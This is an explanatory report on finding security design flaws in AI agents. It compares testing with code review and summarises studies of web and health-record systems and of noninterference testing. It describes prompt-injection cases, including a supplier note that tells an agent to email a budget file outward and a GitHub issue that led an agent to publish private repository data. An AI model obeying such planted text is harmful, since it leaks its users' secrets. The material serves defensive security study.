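# Testing versus code review for finding security design flaws in AI agent systems

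## What is a security design flaw in an AI agent, and how can one look for it?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by choosing and calling tools, which are functions that do things such as read a file or send an email. People connect agents to mailboxes, code repositories and company documents, so a single run may combine secret data, text written by strangers and the power to act on the outside world. The model's training and the agent's design both help keep these apart. The design is a set of rules in ordinary code that keep secret or untrusted data away from certain actions.

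Such a design can be wrong even when the code implements it perfectly. Engineers look for these flaws by testing, which means running the system and watching what it does, or by code review, in which a person, an analysis program or an AI reads the code without running it. Choosing between the two is harder for agents than for ordinary software, because a model's output determines part of what the program does while it runs.

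### An agent with two tools

Suppose an agent has only two tools, `read_file` and `send_email`, and Alice asks it to summarise a note from a supplier and email the summary to her colleague Bob. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that drives such agents. The program sends the model the conversation so far and a description of the tools. The model returns either text for the user or a request to call a tool with certain arguments. If it requests a tool, the program makes the call, appends the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. The loop ends when the model answers in plain text. Alice's task should take one call to `read_file`, one to `send_email` and a closing message.

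Now suppose the supplier's note contains an extra line telling the reader to open `budget.txt` and email it to an outside address. The line enters the conversation as a tool result, and according to lecture slides from UT Austin, the model receives the user's request and the attacker's text as tokens of the same kind. If the model follows the line, it reads the budget and emails it, even though both tools work correctly. This is prompt injection, in which the model follows text in data the agent reads as if that text were an instruction. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, likened it to the "confused deputy", an old problem in computer security in which someone with fewer rights than a program tricks it into misusing its rights.

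Security engineers describe such attacks in terms of sources and sinks. A source is where sensitive or untrusted data enters, and a sink is an action that such data must not reach or control. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) applies this analysis to ChatGPT and argues that an attacker needs both a way to influence the system and a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In Alice's agent, `read_file` is a source of both secrets and untrusted text, and `send_email` is the sink. A defence therefore has to account for both secrets ending up in the body of an email and untrusted text controlling whether the agent sends one, or to whom.

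### Following a label from file to email

Information-flow control tracks both routes by giving each piece of data a label that records whether it is secret or untrusted. It carries the labels through every computation and blocks forbidden flows at the sinks. In the version that Costa and colleagues use, a label records whether the data is trusted and which people may read it. When the program combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who could read both may read it.

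Say that Alice asks for a comparison of `budget.txt` with the supplier's note, to go to Carol, who works for the supplier. The budget carries the label (trusted, {Alice, Bob}) and the note carries (untrusted, {Alice, Bob, Carol}). Once the model has read both, the label of the conversation is their combination, written with the symbol ⊔ and known as the join:

(trusted, {Alice, Bob}) ⊔ (untrusted, {Alice, Bob, Carol}) = (untrusted, {Alice, Bob})

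No one can trace exactly which words in the conversation shaped the model's answer, so the program gives the whole answer this combined label. The request to call `send_email` gets the same label. Before making the call, the program applies two checks, which Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, call "trusted action" and "permitted flow". Trusted action requires that the decision to call the tool arose in a trusted context. Permitted flow requires that every recipient may read the data. This call fails both checks, because the context was not trusted and Carol may not read the data. If Alice had named Bob as the recipient, the call would have passed permitted flow but still failed trusted action, because the email would leak no data but a stranger's text might have caused it. The designer chooses whether to allow such an email. Kolluri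 and colleagues let outgoing data through if either check passes, while Costa and colleagues note that requiring both gives the stronger guarantee.

Label tracking has to cover tools as well. Under the rule of Costa and colleagues, a tool's result takes the join of the labels on the call, on its arguments and on everything the tool may read, and whatever the tool writes takes the same label. Someone therefore has to list what each tool may read and write. Suppose a nightly script that is not part of the agent copies figures from `budget.txt` into `notes.txt`, and `notes.txt` carries a public label. The agent can then read the notes and email them to anyone, and every check will pass. The link from budget to notes is a missing dependency, which is a real influence of one value or component on another that the security mechanism, or the analyst's model of the system, leaves out. The route from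 the budget through the script and notes to the outgoing email is a hidden data path, meaning one that is not visible in any single component.

### A planner that never reads the note

Labels of this kind spread quickly. Once an agent reads one untrusted file, the whole conversation is labelled untrusted, and under a strict trusted-action rule the agent can't send any more email without asking a human. Kolluri and colleagues report that agents with such defences complete up to 30% fewer tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted injections.

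Willison's dual-model pattern, which is older than these label systems for agents, avoids much of this by splitting the work between two models. A privileged model plans and may request tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is regular software, passes data between them. For Alice's first task, the privileged model receives only her request. It requests the supplier's note, and the controller fetches the file, stores the text as `$VAR1` and tells the privileged model only that `$VAR1` exists. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller passes the actual text, including the planted line, to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`. The privileged model then requests an email to Bob with `$VAR2` as the body, and the controller inserts the text. The planted line can spoil the summary but cannot trigger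 a tool call, because the only model that read it has no tools.

The pattern has limits that matter when checking such a system. If Alice asks the agent to do whatever the note requires, the planner cannot choose its steps without learning what is in the note. Willison allowed the planner to receive one kind of output based on untrusted text, an answer from a fixed set of categories that the controller can verify before passing it on. Arguments are another weak point. If Alice says to use the address given in the note, the attacker picks the recipient even though the note has not changed the plan. FIDES, a system from Costa and colleagues, closes this gap by adding labels, so that it can require a trusted recipient while accepting an untrusted body. CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, also combines the pattern with labels. Willison called the pattern "pretty bad", largely because it is complicated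 to build and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model makes the rest of that work useless.

### Flaws, bugs and the ground between them

That mistake could be in the plan or in the code. *Avoiding the top 10 software security design flaws* (Arce, Clark-Fisher and colleagues, 2014) drew the distinction that much of the field uses. An implementation bug is a fault in code that departs from a sound design. A design flaw is a fault in how the system is meant to work, so it remains even if every line of code does what its author intended. One of the paper's ten rules is to keep data strictly separate from control instructions. The plain two-tool agent's design breaks this rule, because its model receives both in the same conversation.

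A clear example of a bug comes from Anthropic's file server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created for connecting models to tools. The server was supposed to open files only inside folders that the user had approved. That rule is sound, but Beber's *EscapeRoute* found that the code enforced it by checking whether the requested path began with the same characters as an approved folder's path. With `/private/tmp/allow_dir` approved, the server would also open `/private/tmp/allow_dir_sensitive_credentials`, a different folder beside it. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), the bug's entry in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, lists it as a high-severity path traversal, and upgrading that one server fixes it.

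The case in Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) has no such repair. A user had connected an agent to a GitHub account with public and private repositories. An attacker can post an issue (a public bug report) on any public repository, and the researchers posted one with hidden instructions. When the user asked the agent to look through the open issues, it fetched data from the private repositories and published it in the public one, including the user's salary and plans to move abroad. Every tool was genuine and worked as intended. Invariant Labs stressed that this was "not a flaw in the GitHub MCP server code itself", and that GitHub could not patch it alone. They suggested, as one remedy, a rule outside the server that limits each session to a single repository. Both cases fit a rule of thumb from Peterson's *Bugs and flaws* (2006) that a developer can fix a bug where it occurs,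 whereas a flaw may need a countermeasure at another level of the system.

Other cases are harder to classify. Beber found a second vulnerability in the same file server. The code checked where a symbolic link (a file that points to another) led, and it detected forbidden targets. But the error handler then checked the folder that held the link instead, and allowed the request. This could be seen as a coding mistake in a few lines or as a recovery procedure designed to fail open. Arce and colleagues name insecure error recovery as a typical place to find design flaws.

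Researchers and vendors sometimes disagree about what a design promised. In 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that user-controlled input could flow into command execution through the way MCP starts local programs, and that Anthropic declined to change the protocol because the behaviour was "expected". Anthropic's position was that developers are responsible for cleaning the input. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* treats the choice as a single flaw and traces to it more than ten high-severity vulnerabilities that are publicly recorded as separate downstream bugs.

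Public vulnerability records tend to describe coding bugs rather than design flaws, so counting design flaws from them gives too low a number. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) studied 295 GitHub security advisories that mention language-model components and found only familiar kinds of coding weakness, mostly injection and unsafe handling of incoming data. They then annotated 100 of the advisories by architectural risk, and 37% of those fell into more than one category. For one advisory, the official entry records a code-injection defect but not how prompts and model output reach it.

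### Two families of method

The methods differ in what the engineer has to supply and in what comes out.

| Method | What it takes as input | What counts as a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Unit test | One component, such as the function that compares recipients with permitted readers | A result that differs from the expected one |
| Integration test | Several components running together, such as `read_file`, the label store and the check before `send_email` | A label that goes missing or changes wrongly between components |
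| Targeted test | A running system and one suspected fault or data path | The suspected event, such as a planted secret in an outgoing email |
| Fuzzing | A running system and many generated or altered inputs | A crash, or a breach of a rule the tester fixed beforehand |
| Penetration test | A system close to its deployed form, and someone playing the attacker | An attack that works |
| Human reading | Code, prompts, settings and any design documents | An argument that some path breaks a security rule |
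| Static analysis (a program that follows fixed rules) | Code, with rules naming the sources and sinks | A path from source to sink with no check on it |
| AI reading | Code and instructions in plain language | A written claim, which may be false |

A paired-run test is a targeted test that runs the system twice with different secrets and compares what an outsider can observe. It checks for violations of noninterference, the property that changing secret inputs never changes what an outsider can observe.

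A failed security test comes with a run that shows the fault. A reviewer gives an argument that may depend on a path the system can never take, so the finding is validated only once somebody triggers the flaw in a running system. However, a reviewer can notice that a rule is missing altogether, which a unit test can't do unless its author had already thought of the rule. Automated tools have traditionally been better at finding bugs than design flaws. In *How to avoid the top ten software security flaws*, McGraw told developers that automating the search for bugs was straightforward, but that automating the search for flaws had barely begun.

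### What a model in the loop does to both

Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* that the programmer fixes most of the workflow in advance in ordinary software, whereas an agent can decide its steps as it goes. This makes an agent's code harder to review. A conventional program for Alice's task would contain one line that reads the note and another that sends the email, and static analysis could connect the two. The agent's code has a single line that calls whichever tool the model has just selected. An analyser that finds no connection between reading the note and sending the email will miss the attack. If it instead assumes that any tool may follow any other, it will report a path from every source to every sink, even in well-defended agents, unless it also accounts for the defence. A person can't check the possible runs one by one either,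 because twenty tools and ten steps give 20¹⁰ sequences of calls, about ten trillion, without counting differences in their arguments.

Part of an agent's program is written as prompts, which are plain text with no fixed meaning for an analyser to rely on. *When Agents Fail* (2026), a study of faults in agents, has a category for bugs in prompts. Newer tools are designed to recover information that the code leaves out. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) surveys some of these tools, including AgentRaft, which builds a graph of calls across tools to look for over-exposed data, and Agent Audit, which combines data-flow analysis with checks on credentials, settings and privileges.

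Testers can see the path the model took, but only for that run. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes three difficulties with testing agents. The same test may pass and then fail even though nothing has changed. Many different answers may be acceptable, so it is hard to specify the right one. There is also no accepted measure of how much of an agent's behaviour a set of tests covers. OpenAI describes a real injection against ChatGPT that worked in half of the trials, so a tester who tried it once had an even chance of seeing nothing wrong. Huo and colleagues also cite a study of open-source agents in which only 7–8% of tests dealt with security, performance or other qualities beyond basic function.

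*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) removes the model's randomness by replacing its replies with scripted ones, which makes a run repeatable. A scripted run is little guide to how the real model would behave, but it suits security designs rather well. A check at `send_email` ought to hold whatever the model outputs, so the tester can script the worst output and see whether the email leaves. This independence from the model also helps reviewers, because the controller, the labels and the check are ordinary code with a fixed meaning. However, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, argue that the most insidious failures of label tracking occur at the boundary between the part of a system that tracks labels and everything around it. The nightly script that copies Alice's budget lies beyond that boundary. A reviewer who reads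 only the agent's code will miss it, and so will a tester whose test machine does not run it.

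## Which method found more flaws in experiments on ordinary software?

Four experiments published between 2011 and 2022 compared a form of code review with a form of testing on the same conventional applications. Code review found more flaws in all four. However, in the only experiment that sorted its findings into design flaws and implementation bugs, testing found most of the design flaws. The code reviewers were people or rule-following programs, and none of the experiments used language models as reviewers or examined an AI agent.

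### Nine versions of one web application

Only one of the four experiments had a person read whole programs. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security*, Finifter and Wagner (2011) used nine programs from an earlier contest, in which nine professional teams, three each using Perl, PHP and Java, had 30 hours to build the same website. The site was a small community portal where members take a personality test and look for people they might like to meet.

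Finifter reviewed all nine versions himself. He listed likely flaws based on the specification and common problems in web applications, searched for each one, and then read the program through. He confirmed every suspected flaw by writing an attack that exploited it, so the review also involved testing. He took about 26 hours to review roughly 21,000 lines of code in total. For testing, the researchers used Burp Suite Professional, an automated scanner that sends attack inputs to a running website without seeing its code. They first clicked through each site by hand so the scanner would know its pages, and afterward they checked its results and removed duplicates.

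The review found 71 vulnerabilities and the scanner found 39, for a combined total of 91. Only 19 were found by both methods, while the review alone found 52 and the scanner alone found 20. The share each method found depended heavily on the type of flaw.

| Type of flaw | What goes wrong | Which method found more |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-site request forgery | Another website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request | Review, in 7 programs; the scanner found none |
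| Broken session management | The site handles logged-in sessions insecurely | Review, in 2 programs; the scanner found none |
| Insecure password storage | The site keeps passwords in plain text or with weak protection | Review, in 7 programs; the scanner found none |
| Authentication or authorization bypass | Someone reaches data or functions without permission | Review |
| Stored cross-site scripting | The site saves an attacker's script, which later runs in other users' browsers | Review |
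| Reflected cross-site scripting | A script sent in a request comes straight back in the page | Scanner |
| SQL injection | The database executes a user's input as a command | Scanner, though there were only 4 in all |

The problems in the first three rows come closest to design flaws. Each was a protection that was missing or wrong across the whole application, and Finifter and Wagner counted it once per program. The reviewer found all 16. The scanner did best where both the attack and its effect are visible from outside, such as when a script sent in a request comes back in the reply. The pages a scanner receives don't show how passwords are stored.

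The reviewer missed 20 flaws. In eight cases he had found a similar flaw elsewhere in the same program, so he evidently knew what to look for but overlooked it. Another eight were in framework code, which he did not read because the source packages contained only what the teams had written for the contest. The scanner attacked the complete running system, including the frameworks. Alice's nightly script raises the same problem of too narrow a scope, and here testing was the method that covered what was left out. For the last four, he had found nothing similar in the same program and may have lacked the knowledge to spot them.

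These results come from one reviewer, one scanner and one small application, and they vary widely between versions. In one Java program the scanner found seven flaws and the reviewer found one, while in another the reviewer found five and the scanner none. The researchers checked whether Finifter improved with practice and saw no sign that his later reviews found more flaws. They did not weigh the flaws by severity.

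### How many flaws did both methods miss?

Finifter and Wagner did not estimate how many flaws escaped both methods, but their figures allow a rough attempt using capture-recapture, a technique that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose that a biologist catches 71 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. A second catch brings in 39 fish, of which 19 carry a mark. If marked fish are as likely as any others to turn up in the second catch, the marked share of that catch should match the marked share of the lake. With N for the total number of fish:

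71 / N ≈ 19 / 39, so N ≈ 71 × 39 / 19 ≈ 146

Applied to the nine programs, this would mean about 146 flaws in all, of which both methods missed about 55.

The calculation needs a fixed set of flaws and a reliable way to tell when the reviewer and the scanner have found the same one. Both conditions are largely met here, since the code did not change and the researchers matched the findings. But the calculation also assumes that the scanner is just as likely to find a flaw the reviewer found as one the reviewer missed, which is far from true here.

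Some flaws were visible to only one method. The scanner was very unlikely to detect the seven cases of insecure password storage, and the reviewer never opened the framework code that held eight of the scanner's findings. This makes the overlap smaller and the estimate too high. Without those 15 flaws, the estimate is 64 × 31 / 19 ≈ 104, and adding them back gives 119 instead of 146. Flaws that are easy for both methods to find cause the opposite error, because they make the overlap larger and the estimate too low.

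Splitting the results by program casts more doubt on the estimated total of 146 flaws. Of the 19 shared findings, 18 came from a single Perl program that had no protection against cross-site scripting. The reviewer found 30 flaws in that program and the scanner found 21, so the formula gives 30 × 21 / 18 = 35, just above the 33 they found. In the other eight programs, the reviewer found 41 and the scanner 18, with one in common, so the formula gives 41 × 18 / 1 = 738. A second shared finding would have halved that estimate to 369, and with none the formula would have divided by zero. The total of 146 combines one program where the methods mostly agreed with eight where they rarely did, so it is a poor guide to either. The low overlap is more informative than any total derived from it, since the two methods agreed on only one of the 58 flaws found outside the Perl program.

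### Bugs and design flaws in health-record systems

*A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques* (Austin, Holmgreen and Williams, 2013) counted design flaws and implementation bugs separately in OpenEMR, Tolven eCHR and PatientOS, three systems that store patient records. Failing to require authentication where it is needed, for example, counted as a design flaw.

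They used static analysis with a commercial tool and three forms of penetration testing. In the first, an automated scanner attacked the running system. In the second, people tried whatever attacks occurred to them. In the third, people followed a systematic plan of 137 tests, which Williams and another researcher, Smith, had derived from written requirements for such systems. Austin's thesis, *Improving the Security of Electronic Health Record Systems* (2011), gives the counts and working hours for the first two systems.

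| Technique | OpenEMR | Tolven eCHR |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | 1,321 findings in 40 hours | 50 in 18 hours |
| Automated penetration testing | 710 in 10 hours | 22 in 1 hour |
| Systematic manual testing | 63 in 67 hours | 37 in 67 hours |
| Exploratory manual testing | 12 in 30 hours | 0 in 15 hours |

The hours counted for each method are not quite comparable. For the automated tools, they include only the time people spent separating real findings from false alarms, although the scanner also ran unattended for several hours on each system. For systematic testing, they include the 60 hours it took to develop the method and write the plan, and all 60 were counted for each system. Running the tests took only six to eight hours per system, so a tester who already had the plan would have made about nine findings an hour on OpenEMR.

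Static analysis found the most implementation bugs, and systematic testing found the most design flaws. In the two systems that Austin describes, the test plan found 83 design flaws and exploratory testing found one. Static analysis found none of those 83. However, 66 of the 83 were failures to keep proper audit records. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022), which later repeated the comparison on another system, notes that 58 of the plan's 137 tests concerned logging and auditing. The plan was good at finding missing records because so many of its tests looked for them. A tester can also check for such a record easily, by using a feature and looking in the log. These results are therefore weak evidence that the same plan would find a hidden path between two components.

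Code review had the advantage on one design flaw. Both systems tried to filter dangerous input but did little to make output safe, so there was no second check on anything the filter missed. The automated scanner did not report this flaw, which Austin attributes partly to the difficulty of seeing from the user interface what the code does with data. Reading the code could reveal it. But people in this experiment read code mainly to check the static analyser's alerts, so the result doesn't show how a careful human review would have compared with the test plan.

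The bug counts also need caution. On OpenEMR, 984 of the 1,321 static-analysis findings were SQL injections, but the program ran all its database queries through one custom function that did not check input properly, so these could be counted as a single bad design decision. The tool also raised many false alarms. It produced 5,036 alerts for OpenEMR, of which 74% were false, and 2,315 security alerts for Tolven, of which 98% were false. For PatientOS, Elder and colleagues report 1,789 alerts, of which 1,644 were false and 145 were real. The researchers could not use the scanner on PatientOS because it worked only on web applications.

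Here too the techniques found mostly different flaws. Static analysis produced 1,371 findings in the first two systems. Exploratory testing found five of these, automated penetration testing five and systematic testing six. Two students later examined Tolven for a university class, using a mixture of tools and manual testing, and found vulnerabilities that all four techniques had missed. One was a script injection that worked in five input fields.

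### A repeat on a larger system

Elder and colleagues tried the same four techniques on OpenMRS, an open-source medical-records system with almost four million lines of code. They judged that this was too much code for people to read, so they used two static analysers instead. They also ran two automated scanners and wrote or selected 131 systematic tests based on a published security standard. For exploratory testing, 62 students from a graduate security course each spent three hours looking for flaws.

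| Technique | Vulnerabilities | More severe ones | Found by no other technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | 823 | 142 | 822 |
| Exploratory manual testing | 185 | 165 | 157 |
| Systematic manual testing | 37 | 32 | 11 |
| Automated scanning | 23 | 17 | 13 |

Static analysis found the most flaws overall, but exploratory testing found the largest number of severe ones. Many of the static-analysis findings were minor. For example, 233 were functions that accepted web requests with too few restrictions, and the researchers moved all of these into the less severe group. Static analysis shared only one finding with any other technique, a configuration mistake that exposed internal details in error pages, and every technique found it.

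Exploratory testing found as many flaws as it did partly because so many people did it. Sixty-two students spent three hours each, a total of 186 hours, whereas the scanners started from only six recorded test cases because one scanner needed so much memory. Elder and colleagues therefore compared efficiency using separate figures from student teams who had tried all four techniques. Exploratory testing averaged 2.22 vulnerabilities an hour, static analysis 1.17, systematic testing 0.69 and automated scanning 0.55. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

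That nearly reverses the earlier ranking, in which automated scanning was by far the fastest technique, at 71 findings an hour on OpenEMR and 22 on Tolven. A difference in counting may explain much of the change. Elder and colleagues counted two alerts as separate vulnerabilities only if a developer could fix them independently, or if it was unclear whether they had the same cause. Under this rule, their scanners' 787 genuine alerts counted as only 23 vulnerabilities, or about 34 alerts each, while the static analysers' 948 genuine alerts counted as 823. The earlier researchers seem to have counted every genuine alert as a vulnerability, but they did not publish their counting rules, so this can't be confirmed. If the scanners' ratio also held for OpenEMR, the 710 findings from scanning it would count as about 21 vulnerabilities.

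Systematic testing also no longer found the most design vulnerabilities. Elder and colleagues sorted vulnerabilities using the OWASP Top Ten, a widely used list of risks to web applications, which has a category called "Insecure Design". Static analysis found 36 vulnerabilities in this category, exploratory testing 26, systematic testing 7 and automated scanning 2. Of these, 8, 8, 5 and 1 respectively were among the more severe. The category differs from the earlier study's "design flaws". It includes some error messages that reveal too much, while missing logs have their own category. Only five of the 131 tests in the new plan concerned logging, so the plan no longer had the questions that produced most of the earlier design findings. Systematic testing still covered the widest range, finding at least one vulnerability in each of the nine OWASP categories the study could assess, while the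 other techniques each covered seven.

Static analysis raised far fewer false alarms than it had in the earlier study. Only 20 of the two analysers' 962 alerts were false, or about 2%. Better tools may explain part of this, but the researchers also judged alerts generously, accepting any that could lead to a security breach even if they knew of no way to exploit it yet. The automated scanners did worse than before, with about 77% of their alerts false, compared with 3% on OpenEMR and about 40% on Tolven in the earlier study. Most of these false alerts came from one scanner's checks for a single type of flaw.

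### Why the results seem to conflict

*Static analysis versus penetration testing* (Scandariato, Walden and Joosen, 2013) reports a smaller experiment with a clearer result in favour of reading code. Nine participants analysed two open-source blogging applications, and they found more vulnerabilities in less time with static analysis than with penetration testing. According to Elder and colleagues, the participants found the penetration-testing tools more fun but thought static analysis was a better starting point for a new security team. The group was small, and the participants used a static-analysis tool rather than reading the code unaided.

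"Reading" and "testing" meant different things in these experiments. The pairings in the three larger ones show how little they overlap.

| | Testing by an automated scanner | Testing by people |
|---|---|---|
| **Reading by a person** | Finifter and Wagner: reading found more, 71 to 39 | No comparison |
| **Reading by an analysis program** | Austin and colleagues and Elder and colleagues: reading found more | Austin and colleagues: reading found more bugs, testing more design flaws. Elder and colleagues: reading found more in total, testing more severe flaws |

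None of the experiments compared a skilled person reading code with a skilled person attacking the running system, which is the comparison that matters most for design flaws. Results for static-analysis tools can't be used as a substitute for results from human reviewers. Finifter and Wagner cite an earlier case study, on defects in general, that compared human reviewers with static-analysis tools on one program. The reviewers found every defect that the tools found.

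These pairings mostly explain the apparent contradiction over design flaws. Finifter read the code with the specification and a list of likely flaws in hand, and he found all 16 application-wide weaknesses, while the scanner found none. The systematic testers on the health-record systems never looked at the code, but they worked from a list drawn from what such systems are supposed to do, and they found design flaws that static analysis missed. In both cases people started from an account of what the system should guarantee, while the tools applied general rules about dangerous inputs and code patterns. For finding design flaws, having that account may matter more than whether people read the code or run it. The later OpenMRS figures cast some doubt on this, because the static analysers matched the exploratory testers on severe "Insecure Design" findings.

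In all four experiments, the total number of flaws was also unknown. *Evaluating and comparing memory error vulnerability detectors* (2021) raised this point about Austin and colleagues, who counted the flaws each technique found without an independent record of the flaws present. Without that total, researchers can't calculate a detection rate. Finifter's review found 78% of the 91 known flaws in the nine programs, but if there were really 146, it found 49%. Each additional technique can change such percentages by adding flaws to the known list, even though the reviewer's work stays the same.

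Researchers can calculate detection rates by using a benchmark whose total number of flaws they already know, but this makes the experiment somewhat less realistic. Elder and colleagues mention three benchmark systems that total 2,654 lines of code, which an expert could read in full in a reasonable time. OpenMRS is about 1,500 times as large.

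## Can a test show that information does not leak?

Testing alone can show that information does not leak only if the system is small enough to try every case. Dijkstra (1970) made the general point in *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* that tests can show that bugs are present, but never that they are absent.

Dijkstra's lecture *On the reliability of programs* gives the example of his university's computer, which multiplied 27-bit numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, and the machine did 2¹⁴ multiplications a second, so trying every pair would have taken 2⁴⁰ seconds, or more than 30,000 years. Random sampling does not solve this, because any practical sample covers a negligible share of the cases and can miss whole classes of critical ones. Dijkstra concluded that engineers have to look inside the mechanism and argue from its structure that if certain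 cases work, all the others must too.

A system may leak information without anything looking wrong in any single run. Multiplication is easier to test, because one wrong product proves a fault.

### What noninterference requires

Suppose that a program P takes a secret s and a public input p, and write P(s, p) for everything an outsider can observe when it runs. Assume for now that P involves no randomness. Then P satisfies noninterference if

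P(s₁, p) = P(s₂, p) for all secrets s₁ and s₂ and every public input p.

For Alice's agent, s could be the contents of `budget.txt`, p her request together with the supplier's note, and P(s, p) the emails that reach people outside the company. If changing the budget never changes those emails, nobody can learn anything about the budget from them.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a version in terms of a program's memory. If two runs start with the same public values and both finish, they must end with the same public values. Researchers call this version termination-insensitive because a program that meets it may still leak information through whether it finishes. A stricter version rules out that leak too, but most practical systems use the weaker one.

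### Why one run can't reveal a leak

Many security rules apply to each run separately. Clarkson and Schneider's example is a rule that a system may not write to the network after reading a file. A single run in which Alice's agent reads the budget and then sends an email breaks this rule.

A single run, however, cannot show that a program violates noninterference. If P outputs o on secret s and public input p, another program could ignore the secret and always print o when given p. That program would produce the same run and leak nothing, whatever o is. Telling the two programs apart requires a second run with the same public input and a different secret. Clarkson and Schneider call conditions like noninterference hyperproperties, meaning conditions on the whole set of runs a system can produce.

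Testers commonly plant a random code in a secret file and search the outgoing email for it. If the code appears, one run is enough to show a leak. A program that ignored the file would have had a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of printing a particular 128-bit code, so a different code in the file would almost certainly have led to a different email. The tester doesn't need a second run to confirm this. Planted codes work well for detecting copied text, but they miss an agent that describes the budget as "tight" or writes to the supplier only when the budget exceeds 50,000.

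A designer can also avoid the second run by enforcing a stricter rule that applies to each run alone, such as the ban on network writes after file reads. But that ban would stop Alice's agent from sending Bob the summary she asked for.

### Running the program twice

The paired-run test follows from the definition. It runs P twice with different secrets but the same public input and otherwise identical starting conditions. If P is deterministic, any difference in public output disproves noninterference. A match rules out a difference only for those two secrets and that public input.

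Verification researchers call this idea self-composition. They join P to a copy, P′, with every variable renamed, and run one after the other. Noninterference for P then means that in any single run of the combined program, if the public variables of P and P′ match at the start, they match at the end. A paired-run test executes the combined program on one choice of inputs, whereas a verifier analyzes its code and tries to prove the claim for all inputs.

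Testers must compare more than two runs to detect violations of some policies. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that splits a secret into k shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it. The system must never output all k shares across its runs. If each run outputs a different share, a tester who compares only two runs at a time will miss the violation when k is three or more. They prove that if k runs are always enough to expose a violation, a verifier can check the policy as a single-run property of k copies of the system running side by side.

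### One value in four billion

This program has a 32-bit secret and leaks for only one value of it:

```
if secret == 3141592653:
    publish(1)
else:
    publish(0)
```

There are 2³² possible secrets, about 4.3 billion. A random pair exposes the leak only if exactly one of its two secrets is the special value, and the chance of that is

2 × (1/2³²) × (1 − 1/2³²) ≈ 1/2³¹,

or about one in 2.1 billion. A tester who tried a million random pairs would have roughly one chance in 2,100 of seeing anything.

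Someone reading the code sees the leak at once and can give the number to a tester, who then needs only one pair to confirm it. This is a small example of Dijkstra's advice, because looking inside the mechanism shows which case to try.

If the program were fast enough, trying every secret once and comparing all the outputs would settle whether the secret leaks. At a microsecond per run, this takes about 72 minutes for a 32-bit secret but more than 500,000 years for a 64-bit one. An agent that needs ten seconds per run would take about 1,360 years even for the 32-bit secret.

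Someone who sees a 0 learns only that the secret isn't 3141592653, which is almost nothing. But noninterference has no degrees of severity, so this program violates it just as a program that publishes the whole secret does. Every login page violates it too, because it reveals whether a guess was right. In practice, the danger depends on whether an attacker can choose the number and repeat the query. If the comparison were "greater than" instead of "equals", 32 well-chosen queries would reveal the entire secret. Garby and colleagues found this kind of repetition, among other problems, in CaMeL, where a retry loop outside the label tracking could leak a secret bit by bit.

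### Planted faults in a small machine

Random testing works much better when the tester chooses inputs with care. Hriţcu, Lampropoulos and colleagues measured the improvement in *Testing Noninterference, Quickly* (2014), which extends a 2013 paper. They tested the rules of an information-flow mechanism rather than one program that uses it. They started with a simulated computer that has seven instructions and labels every number public or secret. Each instruction has a rule that sets the label on its result, and a wrong rule lets some program leak secret data. They used QuickCheck, a tool that generates random inputs, checks a stated property and shrinks any failing case.

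Two randomly generated programs would almost never agree on all their public parts. The researchers therefore generated one starting state and made the second by changing only its secret parts.

The first rules were deliberately naive. QuickCheck produced a four-instruction program that stores a public 1 in memory at a secret address, which is 0 in one run and 1 in the other. Memory holds 1, 0 after the first run and 0, 1 after the second, all of it labelled public, so the position of the 1 reveals the address. QuickCheck also found a leak after the obvious repair, which was to label the stored number secret, because an observer could see which memory cell's label had changed. The next version stops the program if it tries to overwrite public data through a secret address, and QuickCheck found no leak under that rule. Both faults were in the rules themselves, so testing had found design flaws.

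How quickly it found them depended heavily on how the researchers generated the programs. They planted one fault at a time and gave each method five minutes to find it. The table shows the average time to find two of the six faults. In one, the machine labelled the sum of a secret and a public number as public. In the other, the machine blocked forbidden overwrites but put the wrong label on what it stored.

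| How they generated programs | Average steps before stopping | Addition fault | Storage fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions chosen uniformly | 0.47 | 83 seconds | Not found |
| Useful instructions made more likely | 2.69 | 5.3 seconds | Not found |
| Short sequences that make sense together | 3.86 | 0.56 seconds | 38 seconds |
| The same, with more valid addresses | 4.22 | 0.03 seconds | 32 seconds |
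| Each instruction run as it is generated, keeping those that don't crash | 11.6 | 0.0009 seconds | 1.2 seconds |

The uniformly chosen programs usually crashed immediately, most often because they tried to take a number from an empty stack. The last method ran about a seventh as many tests per second as the first but found the addition fault about 95,000 times faster.

Generating better test programs was not always enough to find a fault. After the researchers added jumps and procedure calls, one planted fault went undetected through five minutes of testing with the best generator. It allowed a program to delete the return addresses that procedures need. The test compared only the final contents of memory, and the damage showed up there in few programs. When the researchers instead compared the two runs step by step, skipping stretches where a secret determined the next instruction, they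 found the fault in 1.8 seconds on average. Checking single steps from small, arbitrary starting states took less than half a millisecond.

These stricter comparisons require testers to specify exactly which internal states should look alike. Hriţcu and colleagues call finding such conditions the most creative part of a full security proof. Their fastest tests therefore depended on close study of how the machine works and were far from black-box tests.

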